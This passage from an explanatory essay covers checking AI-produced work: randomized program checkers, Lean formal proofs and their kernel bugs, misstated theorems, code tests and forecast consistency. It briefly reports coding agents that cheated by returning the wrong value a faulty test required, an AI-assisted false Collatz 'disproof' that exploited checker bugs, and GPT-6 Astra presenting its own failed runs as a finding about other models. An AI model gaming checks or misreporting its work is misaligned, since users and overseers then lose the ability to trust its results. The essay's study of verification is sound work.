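The test works just as well whatever caused the error, even if every AI model would make the same mistake or a dishonest provider chose the wrong entry on purpose. But the checker has to toss the coins after it receives the answer, because a provider who knew that the vector would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column without being caught. The test also takes A and B as given, so if the 8 in B should have been a 9, the product of the wrong matrices will still pass.

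### Program checkers

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) gives a general definition of such tests. A program checker receives a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. If P is right on every input, the checker must approve with probability at least 1 − 2^−k, where the user chooses k. If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker must reject it with at least that probability. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may approve or reject.

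The guarantee therefore covers one answer at a time. Ordinary testing gives no such guarantee about the next input, and proving a whole program correct is hard, so a project summary on Grantome presents program checking as a compromise between the two. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to take much less time than the program P, not counting the time it spends running P, so that it couldn't just repeat P's work.

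In one of their examples, P has to decide whether two networks of points joined by lines are identical apart from the labels on their points. Suppose it answers that they are different. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks P whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program will answer yes whenever the coin chose the first and no whenever it chose the second. But if they are identical, P can't tell which one was shuffled and can only guess, so each round gives the checker a 50% chance of catching the wrong answer without solving the problem itself.

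A program can also make its answers easier to check by returning evidence. In the missile-launch experiment, many of the coding agents' programs wrongly reported that the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. A program that answers "yes" could return the centre (5, 0), and anyone could confirm the answer by measuring the distances from the centre to the three points, which are 5, 5 and 1. A "no" needs different evidence, such as two points more than 12 apart. The faulty programs' answer was false, so they could not have supplied valid evidence for it.

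### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is also evidence that is usually easier to check than to find. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a language for writing such proofs. The user states a theorem, somebody supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel runs the same check whether a mathematician or an AI model wrote the proof.

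Until recently, these proofs took too long to write for most purposes. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

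Nobody can read 13 million lines carefully, but a large enough computer can check them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written by a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof, reports that the author's own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

AI models now also prove new theorems this way. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Roughly, a wave may focus extremely sharply for a moment but is much less focused most of the time. The models produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and OpenAI published both. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts raw research data and describes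 asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Once Lean has checked a proof, mathematicians can rely on the theorem even before anyone understands why it is true.

A submission might, through dishonesty or carelessness, prove an easier theorem than the one requested. A program called Comparator prevents this by checking the submission against a fixed statement. In an example from de Moura, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the task is to provide a number and a proof that it is greater than 37. A submission can provide 38 and a proof that 37 < 38, but it cannot change the 37 to a 7.

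### Bugs in the checkers

A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false proof. Lean's developers therefore strongly recommend rechecking proofs with several separately written checkers (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). This also duplicates computation, but only for a small program that does one job. The kernel worked for years with very few serious bugs, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. Patrick Hulin found one that July with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

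A more serious case followed within days. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main separate checker, accepted the "disproof".

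De Moura (2026) explains how this happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The kernel did not check certain parts of one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check those parts but had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel's. The false proof passed both checkers because a part that the kernel did not check contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had adapted that code from the kernel, much as later table-makers copied Vlacq.

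Two checkers with different bugs don't protect against someone who is looking for both bugs. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, independently of the other. A proof with an accidental mistake would pass both once in a trillion times. But those odds don't apply to someone who knows both bugs and can write a proof that exploits them. The same is true of an AI agent whose training rewards it for getting proofs accepted, although Breitner has not yet seen one exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

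Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that separate checkers had brought little benefit for the effort they required. Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, a rival to Lean, knew of no case of one catching a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a separate checker, caught all of them. This is good evidence that the second checker is useful, though Selsam found the mistakes by deliberately searching for them, not in proofs that somebody had relied on.

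Some faults lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short false proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in a function for cutting up text. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A user could detect the false proof by having Lean list the axioms, or basic assumptions, the proof relied on.

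Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction. It doesn't cover the compiler, the program that turns con-leche into machine instructions. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with its own compiler, and to prove that the new version follows the same method.

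The two versions deliberately use the same method, and the proof is the reason to trust it. Using different compilers adds protection where there is no proof. Con-leche still depends partly on the official kernel, because that kernel checked con-leche's own proof. In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and mathematicians used con-leche to recheck it.

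### True theorems that say the wrong thing

A table made from n³ + n instead of n³ has smooth differences, so checking the differences would not reveal the error. A Lean proof can have the same weakness, because the kernel checks the statement it receives, not whether that statement is what the user meant.

Xena gives a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and Lean will never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made such a mistake in formulating the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

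When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis required the sum of two primes minus the target to be 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for every even target from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, although among 999,998 targets the pair had the right sum only for 6. Adding more checkers would not have helped, but trying the statement on 20 exposed the mistake immediately.

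Mismatches also occur without any intention to mislead. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new results, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, so the danger was mainly to readers who assumed that Lean had checked every result that came with Lean code.

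Even so, the Lean proofs were valuable. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 within four days. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean version, and Xena attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which Lean's kernel would have caught.

For some theorems, just reading the statement is a large job. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. In the AI company Axiom's Lean version, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, written by AI. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. A proof is evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, as in the Fermat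 example, but not against mistakes of the Goldbach kind.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers from December 2026 about spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. That check did not cover the papers' further result that infinitely many such spaces exist.

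A correct Lean proof also does not show that the written argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but anyone who took the Lean proof as a check of the original argument would have trusted a wrong formula.

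Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker bound. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the main theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger bound.

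They also prove that no program can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing and translate it faithfully. A mathematician can still check the translation of a short statement by reading it and testing it on small cases. For a long statement, two people could each write a formal version from the original and have Lean check that the versions are equivalent. A disagreement would reveal a mistake by one of them, but a shared misreading would go undetected, as it did among the teams writing programs from one specification.

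### Code that passes its tests

Most software has no complete proof of correctness, so developers rely on tests with known answers. These tests can miss rare faults, as they did in 21 of the programs that coding agents wrote for the missile-launch experiment. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing the experiment's 200 random tests.

More tests of the same kind would help catch rare faults, but they wouldn't correct a wrong idea of what the program should do. The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments passed a faulty test by returning the wrong value that the test required. Somebody has to check the specification for code, just as for theorems.

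Proving a property of the code covers every input instead of a sample. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems guarantees that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't show that lean-zip compresses anything.

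*who watches the watchers* then looked for bugs by running lean-zip on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Over 105 million runs, the program's own code had no memory errors, according to the extract quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The proofs had therefore removed a whole class of faults, but the search found two bugs outside what they covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

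### Answers with no complete test

For forecasts, advice and judgements about research, nobody knows a test that every good answer passes and every bad one fails. Good advice has no exact definition, unlike a matrix product. Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but the outcomes arrive late, and a single one is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. If a model gives a 30% chance of a recession and the recession happens, 30% may still have been a reasonable estimate.

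Users can still test whether related answers are consistent. The probabilities that an event will happen and that it will not must add up to 100%. A bill cannot be more likely to pass by June than by the following December, and the probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one. A person who knows nothing about politics can apply these rules.

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 45% chance that it will not. The total is 115%, so whatever the true probability is, the two errors must add up to at least 15 percentage points. The user knows there is a mistake but not which answer is worse. The second answer implies a 55% chance that the bill will pass, so one sensible compromise is the average, 62.5%.

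Forecasters often measure accuracy by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast that the bill will pass | Score if it passes | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| 55% | 0.203 | 0.303 |
| Average of the two scores above | 0.146 | 0.396 |
| 62.5% | 0.141 | 0.391 |

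In both cases, the compromise improves on the average score by 0.075², or about 0.006. This improvement is certain but small. Removing a 15-point contradiction improves accuracy much less than knowing whether the bill has enough votes.

Consistent forecasts can also be badly wrong. Like the values in a smooth table, they may all rest on one wrong assumption. A model that gives a bill a 70% chance of becoming law and a 30% chance of failing passes the consistency test even if the bill has almost no chance, and so does a model that answers 50% to every question. A developer could make any model pass by calculating the second answer from the first.

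Researchers need to know the correct answers to measure how many errors a consistency test misses. On Zhang and colleagues' financial questions, such a test would have missed nearly half of the errors. There is no reason to assume the same share for legal advice or research plans.

Another partial test is to mix in questions with known answers, as the SETI@home team did when they ran their program on the signal from Voyager 1. For forecasts, these could be questions about events that happened after the model's training ended, provided the model cannot look them up. The results are a good guide only if the test questions resemble the real ones, because a model that forecasts elections well may be poor at forecasting wars.

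Parts of a larger judgement may also have exact checks. A user can look up the cases cited in a legal opinion, add up the figures in a financial plan or rerun the code behind a research report. When GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a finding about other models, counting the missing answers would have exposed the problem. However, somebody had to think of counting them, and a report with no missing answers may still address the wrong question.
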